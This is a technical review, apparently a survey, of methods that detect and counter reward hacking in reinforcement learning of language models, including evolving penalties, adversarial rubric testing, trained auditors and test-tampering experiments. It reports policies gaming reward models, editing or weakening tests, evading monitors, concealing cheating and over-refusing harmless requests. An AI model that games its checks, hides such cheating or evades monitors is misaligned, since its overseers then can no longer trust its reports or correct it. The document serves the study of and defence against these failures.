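The policy trained with RLAR scored 93.7% on GSM8K. RLAR's programs could extract the final answer in the requested format and compare it with the known one, while learned reward models scored qualities such as conversational style. GSM8K performance dropped sharply when Feng and colleagues removed the tool that writes these programs, which suggests that the programs contributed to the score.

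Their usage figures complicate this, though. Learned reward models handled 96.4% of scoring calls, and about 30% of the training examples were maths problems, so programs can't have checked most of the maths answers. A mixture also wasn't necessary to avoid the collapse. Policies trained with GPT-5 as the only judge scored 92.0% on GSM8K, and those trained with scorers the researchers assigned to each task by hand scored 95.3%.

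A separate test compared choosing one reward model for each example with averaging the scores of several. On 400 examples from RewardBench 2, the best single reward model passed 87.2%. When GPT-5.1 chose one of 50 reward models for each example, the pass rate was 90.4%. Averaging the top two models gave 87.4%, the top ten 77.9% and all 50 51.5%. Choosing at random among the 50 gave 78.4%, so weak models alone probably don't explain the drop. Reward models use different scales, and a plain average gives the most influence to those with the widest range of scores.

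RLAR selects reward models automatically, relying on the descriptions their developers publish. Feng and colleagues warn that outdated or exaggerated claims in those descriptions could lead it to select the wrong model.

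## Can defences that update during training keep up?

Most combinations of scorers stay fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can eventually reach responses that all of them overrate. Some developers therefore change the reward as training proceeds, as RIVAL did when it retrained its reward model between rounds. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Find a behaviour that earns high reward and may not make responses better.
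2. Confirm that it is an exploit.
3. Change the reward so that the behaviour no longer pays.
4. Continue training, and repeat.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes the loop in a full-scale training run. The developers regularly audited records of the models' work and used what they found to repair the training environments. A grading agent also set the reward of each confirmed exploit to zero before the training code compared responses. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, though this figure excludes any that the grader missed.

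The second step matters because a mistaken fix can penalise good work. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed fixes while training policies for writing and role play. Every five training steps, a language model reviews recent responses and their scores, identifies a fault and proposes several changes to the reward. The system then rescores the same responses under the old reward and each proposed version. A new version must correct the faulty scores, preserve the scores of good responses, and still separate responses to the same prompt. If none does, the system keeps the old reward. Li and colleagues report that even a comprehensive reward became unreliable when they kept it fixed, and that the evolving reward produced the best policies according to all three judges.

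### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that keeps an ordinary preference reward model and subtracts penalties that a language model writes during training. Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. Labels mark the responses that scored above the average for their prompt. The proposer looks for flaws in those, because training already discourages the rest.

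The proposer describes each flaw in a sentence or two, so that another model can check for it in a single response. It must find the flaw in responses to at least two prompts, and a second pass discards any candidate that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every training response against the whole list. The reward becomes

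$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A response with three listed flaws loses 1.5 points. When no response in a sample triggers a penalty, the system removes it. The proposer works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. The judge, however, has to read 512 responses at every step, or about 100,000 in a run.

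Dynalize has no equivalent of EvoRS's replay test. Its proposer is instructed to be conservative, but the system doesn't measure whether a new penalty improves the responses. The check for overlap was also imperfect. Five of the 20 penalties from the counselling experiment describe some form of unrequested explanation, so a reply could receive several penalties for a single explanation while they were active together.

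### Results in counselling and fiction

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories. They tested the counsellor on MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 patients for ten turns each and another rates the conversations from 1 to 6. They scored the stories out of 100 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

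| Training | MindEval (best / final) | Creative writing (best / final) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 / 3.37 | 58.9 / 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 / 3.80 | 62.1 / 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Baldo and colleagues write that Dynalize stops this decline, but the final scores with Dynalize are also below its best ones, so it may only have slowed the decline. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints would produce a small gap anyway.

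About half of the MindEval gain late in training came from one of the five criteria, which covers the faults the penalties target, repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the gain wasn't only stylistic. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations, but two other language models rated the same conversations and found gains at least as large. No clinicians rated the conversations.

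Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as quickly until step 47, when the method added a penalty for conversational filler. A sample of 32 responses makes some delay unavoidable. If 2% of responses show an exploit, a sample has about a 13% chance of containing it under two different prompts. At 10%, the chance is about 84%, but the proposer still has to recognise the exploit as a flaw.

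Training on whole conversations didn't prevent gaming either. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model had access to the earlier ones. MindEval scores again rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with them.

These experiments compare Dynalize only with the reward model alone, with one run of each. A run with all 20 penalties active from the start would show whether discovering them during training works better than using a good fixed list.

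### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploits and thousands of examples, which is what a developer would need to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. For each new training pair, they chose a preferred response that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired it with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

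Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When the researchers trained a policy on the new reward model alone, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, just as before. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

The researchers say that the 15 penalties Dynalize found with the new reward model are mostly different from the first 20. Some are clearly new, such as one against replies of a single word or fragment, like "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted unnecessary words, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too strongly. But at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier penalties, including two against asking several questions at once. Retraining therefore seems to have left some old exploits in place and opened the way to new ones. It's hard to say how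 much the lists would differ by chance, because nobody ran Dynalize twice with the same reward model.

This was a single round of retraining. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which repeated retraining steadily reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

### Attacking a rubric before training on it

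Dynalize can act only after the policy has begun to use an exploit. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, look for exploits earlier. Their method, RRI, trains a policy on expert tasks that have no answer key. A language model writes medical tasks and a rubric for each, with points for required content and deductions for errors. The system then tests each rubric:

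1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while withholding all real medical content.
2. The same model answers the task honestly without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, where 1 is full marks.
4. If the rubric fails, the model rewrites the task and rubric, and a new adversarial answer tests the result. The system adopts a rewrite only if it reduces the exploit's lead.

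After at most two rewrites, the task enters training, even if the adversary still wins.

The system continues to repair its rubrics during training. A language model compares the policy's answers without seeing the rubric. If it ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, the system treats the higher-scoring answer as an exploit and proposes new criteria to correct the ranking. Each new criterion must either award points to the better answer but not the exploit, or deduct points from the exploit but not the better answer. In one case, the original rubric gave credit for mentioning why a missed collarbone dislocation matters. The new criterion required the answer to say that about 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest. The system also uses the exploits to revise its instructions for writing future rubrics.

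In the main run with a 9-billion-parameter policy, the system patched the rubrics in 293 cases and then attacked them again. The adversary found a new exploit in 247 of those cases (84%), and the system patched these in a second round. The system allows only two rounds per case, so these figures don't show whether the second patches held.

Patching seems to work better when a program does the scoring. One likely reason is that a fixed program applies the same rule to every answer, whereas a judge has to interpret each new wording. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a similar cycle for benchmarks that test AI agents. Three rounds of patching removed most of the exploits on four benchmarks with strong isolation and fixed scoring rules, but less secure benchmarks remained easy to exploit after a patch.

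### When the adversary still wins

A separate log from the same RRI run covers 2,796 tasks whose rubrics failed the test before training and were then rewritten by the system. Before the rewrites, the honest answer outscored an answer designed to be useless on 0.1% of these tasks. Afterwards it did so on 33%, but its lead reached the full margin of 0.20 on only 22% of the tasks. On the other 67%, the useless answer still scored at least as well as the honest one.

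The policy didn't necessarily exploit 67% of the tasks, because the adversary had read the rubric and was trying to game it, while the policy may rarely write such evasive answers. Some of the 67% may also reflect weak honest answers rather than loose rubrics, since an honest answer can lose because it lacks a fact that the stricter rubric requires. The rewrites did help, cutting the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. But if the policy started to write evasively, it would lose little or no reward on that 67% of tasks, so an exploit could spread most easily there.

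Dai and colleagues kept these tasks because requiring the full margin would have discarded nearly four-fifths of the rewritten tasks. They tested the resulting policy on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter policy | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.329 |
| Generated tasks and rubrics, fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Instructions revised during training, no adversary | 0.506 |
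| Full RRI | 0.533 |

Training did not use the physicians' rubrics, so this is good evidence that the full method improved the policy. Three earlier rubric methods scored between 0.433 and 0.502. But the adversary and its repairs account for only 2.7 of the 10.9 points that RRI gained over fixed instructions, and revising the instructions accounts for the rest. Each score comes from one training run, so the 2.7-point gain is also less certain.

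### Training a hacker and an auditor

RRI's adversary follows a fixed prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train theirs. Adversarial Reward Auditing, or ARA, begins with a rehearsal against a frozen reward model. A policy called the Hacker learns to maximise

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. $R$ is the reward model's score, and $A$ is the probability that a response is genuine according to the Auditor, a small neural network. The Hacker does best when it scores highly without being detected. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's output, including a store of old exploits so that it doesn't forget them.

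The Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state instead of the text. Its genuine examples are responses that annotators preferred and that also pass a separate check. Choosing the exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. For each prompt, the researchers take the direction in the hidden states from the rejected response to the preferred one as a rough guide to what the annotators valued. They then calculate

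$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures how closely the Hacker's response follows the preferred direction, and is 1 for a perfect match. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G = 2$. The suspicion score $S$ is then 0.2 if $C = 0.9$ and 1.8 if $C = 0.1$. Only responses with high $S$ become examples of exploits.

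After the rehearsal, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$, a response keeps 79% of its reward if the Auditor gives it a probability of 0.89, the average for genuine responses. It keeps only 4% if the Auditor gives it 0.21, the average for exploits. This method works as intended only if scores are positive, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it. Developers would need to rescale a reward model that gives negative scores.

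The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the reward model on the Hacker's examples and used no Auditor.

| Measure | Before | Ordinary reward | Retrained | ARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up correct answers when challenged | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
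| Games coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves coding problems | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

ARA reduced all three exploits with little or no loss of usefulness, and results were similar with two other models. Retraining also did well, achieving between 64% and 85% of ARA's reduction in each exploit, but it reduced helpfulness more. This doesn't contradict Dynalize's retraining test, because Beigi and colleagues measured exploits they had chosen in advance, while Baldo and colleagues measured overall quality, which any new exploit could lower.

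Beigi and colleagues argue that ARA beats retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor works throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training. Its advantage may instead come from judging responses separately from the reward model's score. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a frozen detector built from an earlier checkpoint also kept gaming low in three training runs on a coding task, with checks at 360 and 720 steps.

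ARA took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs. It also requires access to the reward model's hidden states, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have.

### Splitting a learned reward into two parts

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward from the behaviour of a policy that has already finished training. It uses the formula given earlier for the best policy, which implies that training raises a response's probability more if its reward is higher. The method trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original policy. The network's scores serve as an estimate of the reward. In tests with five known reward models, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real scores.

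A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the hidden state behind each score into features that people can interpret. The reconstructed reward becomes a sum of the features' contributions:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, $\omega_i$ is its effect on the reward, and $c$ is a constant. The researchers compare ordinary responses with a set of known exploits. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the exploits and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a test of length bias, they flagged 22 features, including restating points and adding needless caveats. The flagged features make up the hacking part of the reward, $\hat{R}_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest the clean part, $\hat{R}_{\text{clean}}$.

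There are four ways to repair the policy:

- **Clean reward:** continue training on $\hat{R}_{\text{clean}}$ alone.
- **Penalty:** train on $\hat{R}_{\text{clean}} - \eta \hat{R}_{\text{hack}}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty.
- **Limit:** maximise $\hat{R}_{\text{clean}}$ while keeping the average of $\hat{R}_{\text{hack}}$ below a ceiling. The training code raises the penalty when the policy exceeds the ceiling and lowers it otherwise.
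- **Distillation:** sample several responses to each prompt, keep the best one under the penalised reward if its hacking part is small, and fine-tune the policy on these responses.

The first two columns of results below come from an experiment with a simulated true reward, and the third comes from a policy that had become too cautious. InfoRM is an earlier method that trains a reward model to discard irrelevant information.

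| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The penalty worked best on these measures, and the share of harmful requests the policy refused rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The limit did nearly as well and doesn't require developers to choose $\eta$. Distillation achieved roughly 70% to 80% of the penalty's improvement with half the computation, because it needs no reinforcement learning.

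### What each method needs and what it can find

| Method | When it acts | What it needs in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynalize | During training | A model that can recognise flaws and another to check every response |
| RRI | Before and during training | A model that can answer the tasks honestly, and a judge |
| ARA | Rehearsal before training, fixed gate during it | Preference pairs, a check for genuine responses, and the reward model's hidden states |
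| IR³ | After training | Responses from before and after training, and about 100 to 500 labelled exploits |

IR³ is the least suited to shortcuts that nobody has named, because someone has to collect examples of the exploit first. Dynalize can find them, but its proposer's prompt already listed length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical exploits, so it did not discover these in counselling replies fully independently. Dynalize's penalty against stories with ever-growing cosmic stakes is better evidence that it can find unexpected exploits.

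RRI's adversary can find fewer kinds of exploit than its success rate suggests. Its prompt forbids it to invent facts, but when Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits from training, a third contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. The test before training can't reveal these exploits, so RRI depends on the later comparison of the policy's answers to find them. The repairs only partly address the problem, because 81% of the new criteria in the main run awarded points for correct content and didn't deduct any for a false statement elsewhere in the answer.

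ARA's Hacker can discover exploits without being given a list of them, but what the Auditor learns from one exploit transfers unevenly to others. An Auditor trained on length bias cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% achieved by one trained on sycophancy. An Auditor trained on code gaming cut it only to 54.8%.

### When the detector is wrong

Dynalize deducts half a point from a response it wrongly flags, while ARA can take away nearly the whole reward. At the chosen settings, ARA's Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of high-scoring responses of each kind, and genuine ones lost about a fifth of their reward on average. Its AUROCs in a broader test, 0.79 to 0.84, were too low for such small error rates, so the Auditor probably makes more mistakes on other responses.

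An error in RRI can be worse than a missed exploit, because the policy learns something false from a false criterion. In 14% of the classified exploits, the rubric was wrong, out of date, or required one of several acceptable conventions. If IR³ flags a useful feature by mistake, the clean reward only leaves it out, but the penalty trains the policy to avoid it.

A policy can also learn to game any detector that affects its reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies can learn to evade accurate detectors, and that whether a detector's errors follow an exploitable pattern matters more than its accuracy measured before training.

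ARA prepares for new exploits by training its Auditor against a Hacker that tries to evade it. The Auditor is then frozen, so its protection may weaken if a later policy trains for longer or finds a strategy that the Hacker never tried. Dynalize can add a penalty for a new exploit, but the policy may reword the exploit, as happened when Liu, Mou and colleagues patched their simulated regulations. The five overlapping penalties against explanations, which appeared between steps 25 and 177, could be a sign of such rewording, or the proposer may only have repeated itself. IR³'s clean reward is also a learned scorer with errors, so a policy trained on it for long enough could find a new exploit. The developer would then need new labelled examples to repair the reward.

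## When is one fix enough, and when are layers needed?

A single fix is enough if it catches every form of a shortcut and leaves the policy nothing else worth exploiting. Developers rarely know in advance whether a fix will do this, but they can check three conditions.

Whether one fix is enough depends partly on whether the shortcut is correlated with others. A single fix can work for an isolated quirk, such as a preference for a particular word. But correcting for length may cause bias substitution, where the reward model relies on another shortcut instead, because length is correlated with confidence, refusal and many other features.

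Whether one fix is enough also depends on whether a rule can check for the shortcut. A program can compare two files or count words, but it can't determine whether a confident tone is justified, so a fix for overconfidence usually needs another learned scorer with errors of its own.

Whether one fix is enough also depends on how hard the developer optimises the policy. In a coding experiment in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, researchers put a detector's output directly into the training loss as a penalty. The two best versions kept cheating low for about 300 steps, and a developer who stopped there would have judged the fix sufficient. By the end of training, however, cheating was still low in only two of their six runs. At step 720, none of the detectors used this way flagged known examples of cheating at its original threshold, even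 in the runs where cheating had stayed low.

If one fix is not enough, the value of adding more depends on whether they fail on the same responses.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a developer uses three checks, any of which can reject a response, and each misses 10% of exploits. If the misses are independent, an exploit passes all three 0.1% of the time. If half of each check's misses are common to all three, about 5% of exploits pass. The table shows how much this difference matters when a policy makes many distinct attempts.

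| Checks | Chance that an exploit passes | Chance that at least one of 64 passes | Average attempts until one passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Three, independent misses | 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| Three, half of misses shared | 5% | 96% | 20 |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth | 0.5% | 27% | 200 |

When checks share errors, tripling their number only doubles the time until an exploit gets through. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring the pass rate below 5%, but adding one check of a different kind cuts it tenfold.

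If a training run has 256 responses per step and 1% of them attempt an exploit, it produces 20 attempts in about eight steps and 1,000 in about 390. Once an exploit passes, training makes it more common, so a low pass rate mostly delays exploitation. The calculation ignores that real attempts resemble one another.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make the same errors, as the ensemble experiments showed. Wahi suggests comparing defences by what they act on. One may improve the proxy, while others restrict the policies considered, detect disagreement between scorers, or stop developers from deploying an unverified change. Defences that act on different things are more likely to fail on different responses. A developer can check whether they do by running all of them on the same known exploits and counting how many exploits get past every defence.

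### When one fix was enough

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a single fix being enough, though it involves tampering with tests rather than gaming a learned reward model. The policy had to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It received one file to complete and another containing the test, and it could rewrite both. Passing the test earned the reward, so the policy could also earn it by weakening the test or substituting an easier problem. The researchers could compute the true reward exactly by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

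They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems. Two fixes worked well by themselves:

- Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The policy solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition.
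- Deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from the 1-point reward for a detected cheat brought cheating below 20%, while honest performance kept improving. Larger deductions worked better.

The deductions also helped on other tasks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the deduction increased. Telling the policy in its prompt not to alter the tests suppressed cheating too, but worked much less well overall, because the stricter wording drove honest performance to zero and the milder wording left it near 40%.

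A penalty could work alone here because every way to cheat requires editing a file, so comparing the files can catch them all. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with a monitor that recognised only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. Under a penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped replacing the test and learned instead to delete the check that each number is used only once. It did this on about 26% of attempts, but a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

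A single sentence can be enough when the problem is an unclear instruction. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents that faced a test contradicting the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of their attempts overall. With an added sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. This result is also from outside learned reward models, and it probably wouldn't carry over to a policy trained on a faulty one, because a clearer prompt doesn't stop the reward model from giving extra points for padding.

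### Replacing the scorer

When a reward model has several faults, replacing it may work better than adding a correction for each. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They used learned reward models, which the *Countdown-Code* experiments did not.

The first reward model was an ordinary one, trained on 200,000 comparisons, that gave each response a single score. A policy trained against it with GRPO wrote long responses and added passages explaining how well it had met the request. Some of its output became unreadable.

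The replacement was a pairwise generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses together. It writes principles for judging them, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each. The training method also changed. For each prompt, the system picks one of the policy's own responses at random as the reference. A response that beats the reference gets a reward of 1 and any other gets −1, so a response that wins by a huge margin because of some quirk gets no more than one that wins narrowly. The system discards a prompt if nearly all the responses to it win or nearly all lose, partly to stop the policy from learning superficial features of an unusual reference.

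The first two rows of the table show the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with each scorer. The third shows a separate model trained on written examples, without reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average score that another reward model assigned on an in-house test. Jia and colleagues had found that this reward model agreed well with human ratings.

| Training | Mean length | Mean added explanation | Test score |
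| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise reward model | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 |
| Written examples only | 1,251 | 125 | 3.31 |

Replacing the scorer reduced both shortcuts. About 60% of the drop in length came from less added explanation, and the remainder came from shortening the rest of the text.

The new scorer correctly predicted human preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the old one, yet it produced a better policy. A developer who chose between them by benchmark accuracy, the usual measure, would have kept the old scorer, which the policy gamed.

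Human ratings support the change less strongly. When the policies were trained from a different starting model, annotators preferred the pairwise scorer's policy in 28 cases and the ordinary scorer's in 18, and rated them equal in 120. Jia and colleagues changed both the scorer and the training method, so the improvement could come from either. The experiment shows that a replacement can fix two shortcuts, but it can't establish whether a replacement works better than two layers because they did not test the old reward model with added penalties for length and explanation.

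### When layers did better

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied several parts of training at once. Their policies were Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Given an image and a question, each policy had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. The rewards were automated checks, not models trained on preferences. The weakest reward scored only the structure of the output and favoured refusal. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A larger language model judged whether each response gamed the reward.

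Improving the reward and using a larger model each reduced gaming, and doing both reduced it further. Even with the better reward and the largest model, however, 26.4% of responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method also mattered. In a separate stress test that gave a large reward to one exact refusal phrase, the judge classed 48% to 53% of responses as gaming under GRPO and 67% to 68% under RLOO, another common method. Yao and colleagues conclude that failures compound across reward, algorithm and scale, and that no single change is sufficient. Their evidence is good for reward and scale, which they tested in combination, but weaker for the algorithm, because they compared algorithms under a different reward.

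Adding a layer did not always help. When the researchers added a keyword check for visual evidence to the better reward, gaming rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every model size, because a policy could satisfy the check by naming objects without using the image. On a chart-reading task, a check by a vision-language model lowered gaming from 10.0% to 8.5%. The second check may have helped because it was more reliable, but the task was also different.

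*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested two layers separately and together. Eight models worked as coding agents on nine problems with faulty tests that could fail a correct solution. Some agents received a written ban on cheating, some a tool for reporting a faulty test, and some both. This study is further from learned reward models because the experiment did not involve training the agents.

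The table shows the rate of gaming or cheating in both studies. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the two changes are a larger model (32 billion parameters instead of 2 billion) and the better reward. In Gomez's study, they are the reporting tool and the written ban. The last column shows the expected rate if each change had the same proportional effect with or without the other.

| Study | Neither | First change | Second change | Both | Expected with both |
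| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yao and colleagues | 42.6% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| Gomez | 23.6% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 6.2% |

In both studies the combined result is close to the expected one, so on average neither layer made the other redundant.

In Gomez's study, all eight models had their lowest cheating rate with both layers, and six of them reached zero. Four of those six had already reached zero with the ban alone, so a second layer could not lower their measured rate. The other two reached zero only with both layers. Each rate comes from 45 attempts, so a model with no observed cheating could still have a true rate of several percent.

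The layers also share a weakness that the averages don't show. Two Gemini models produced all 19 remaining cases. One of them cheated slightly more with either layer alone than with neither, and cheated less only with both.

Gomez argues for combining controls whose failures are uncorrelated. Monitoring fails if an agent never writes down its reasoning, a sandbox fails if the agent is capable enough to escape it, and a reporting tool fails if the agent doesn't use it. In this experiment, though, the two layers overlapped, because the tool's instructions also told agents that reporting was better than gaming the tests.

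### Does any of this remove the incentive?

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that better monitors don't remove the underlying problem. Suppose an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Improving the monitor helps, but it leads to a repeated contest between monitor and agent, in which one failure by the monitor could be disastrous if the AI is capable enough.

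A penalty for cheating can backfire by encouraging concealment. Suppose a policy can't do a task honestly, and cheating earns 1 point. A monitor cancels the reward when it detects cheating, which it does 90% of the time if the cheating is open and 30% if it is concealed. Concealment takes effort worth 0.1 points. Open cheating then earns 0.1 points on average, concealed cheating 0.6, and giving up 0. Without the monitor, open cheating would earn the most.

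In general, a penalty can favour concealment when hiding reduces the chance of detection by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of hiding (*Fixed or just hidden?*, 2026). When an agent is confident that it can do the task, honest work is the better option and the penalty restores honest effort. This may be why penalties worked for Khalifa and colleagues, whose policy could learn to solve most of the problems.

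Defenders of layers can reply that designers could impose a penalty as well as cancel the reward. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 points makes concealed cheating worse than giving up. The penalty has to exceed 3 points if the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and no penalty is large enough if the monitor can't distinguish concealed cheating from honesty. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that even rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which attempts the auditor will check. A policy can't erase a text response it has submitted, which meets part of this condition, but the auditor still has to recognise the shortcut.

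Large penalties are hard to impose under GRPO. If seven of eight responses earn 1 point and the eighth is penalised, GRPO's normalisation gives it an advantage of about −2.5 whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. *TAP* (2026) describes a test of this on agents that could check for danger before acting. When the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8, most risky attempts still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first.

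Another response is to reduce the gain from cheating. When agents can erase the evidence, Gans and Holden suggest giving them credit for stopping. A reward model could likewise give some credit for an honest "I don't know", so that the policy gains less by bluffing.

Developers can also keep the monitor out of the reward. Ward and colleagues' GRAFT method adds two sets of parameters to the policy. Ordinary attempts update both sets, while attempts that the monitor flags update only one, which the developers delete after training. The policy never loses reward for being caught, so training doesn't favour evasion. In the *Countdown-Code* task, deleting those parameters cut cheating from up to 38% of attempts to almost none, including cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The remaining policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

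One toy task in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) resembles a reward model with favoured words. The reward gave a bonus for "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and the monitor detected all except "indeed". A penalty taught the policy to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT avoided this. Hu, Ward and colleagues note that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

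Baum's argument applies most directly to fixes that detect and punish a behaviour. A fix that stops the scorer from rewarding a feature, as ODIN does by discarding its length head, removes the incentive for that shortcut but leaves the scorer's other errors in place. The argument also doesn't show that training makes a model pursue reward in general. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence of such a motive, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. A policy can still learn an exploit without pursuing reward in general, because training reinforces whatever scores highly.

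### What layers cost

Layers can reject good work as well as exploits. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of good responses and their errors are independent, together they reject 14% of them. The independence that makes it harder for exploits to pass also makes false rejections add up.

A penalty that is too large has a similar effect. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares two ways to discourage cheating on coding tasks. One subtracts a fixed amount from a response's training signal according to how strongly it shows signs of cheating. The other, which worked better, scales the signal down, mainly for cheating responses that earned a high reward. As the researchers made the subtraction stronger, it increasingly affected legitimate solutions, and accuracy fell at the highest setting.

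Accuracy can fall even when combined defences work as intended, as it did with the gate that kept an easily earned reward for brevity from dominating.

The defences vary widely in how much computation they need. A generative scorer has to write a critique for every comparison, which takes far more computation than producing one number. Training such a scorer can also take a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues' system skipped prompts that the scorer always judged correctly or always judged wrongly, because it could learn nothing from them. Late in training it was discarding more than 95% of prompts, and the researchers had to stop early. Methods that repair a reward during training also need computation for repeated rounds of finding and checking exploits, and in the rubric experiment the adversary usually broke the first repair.

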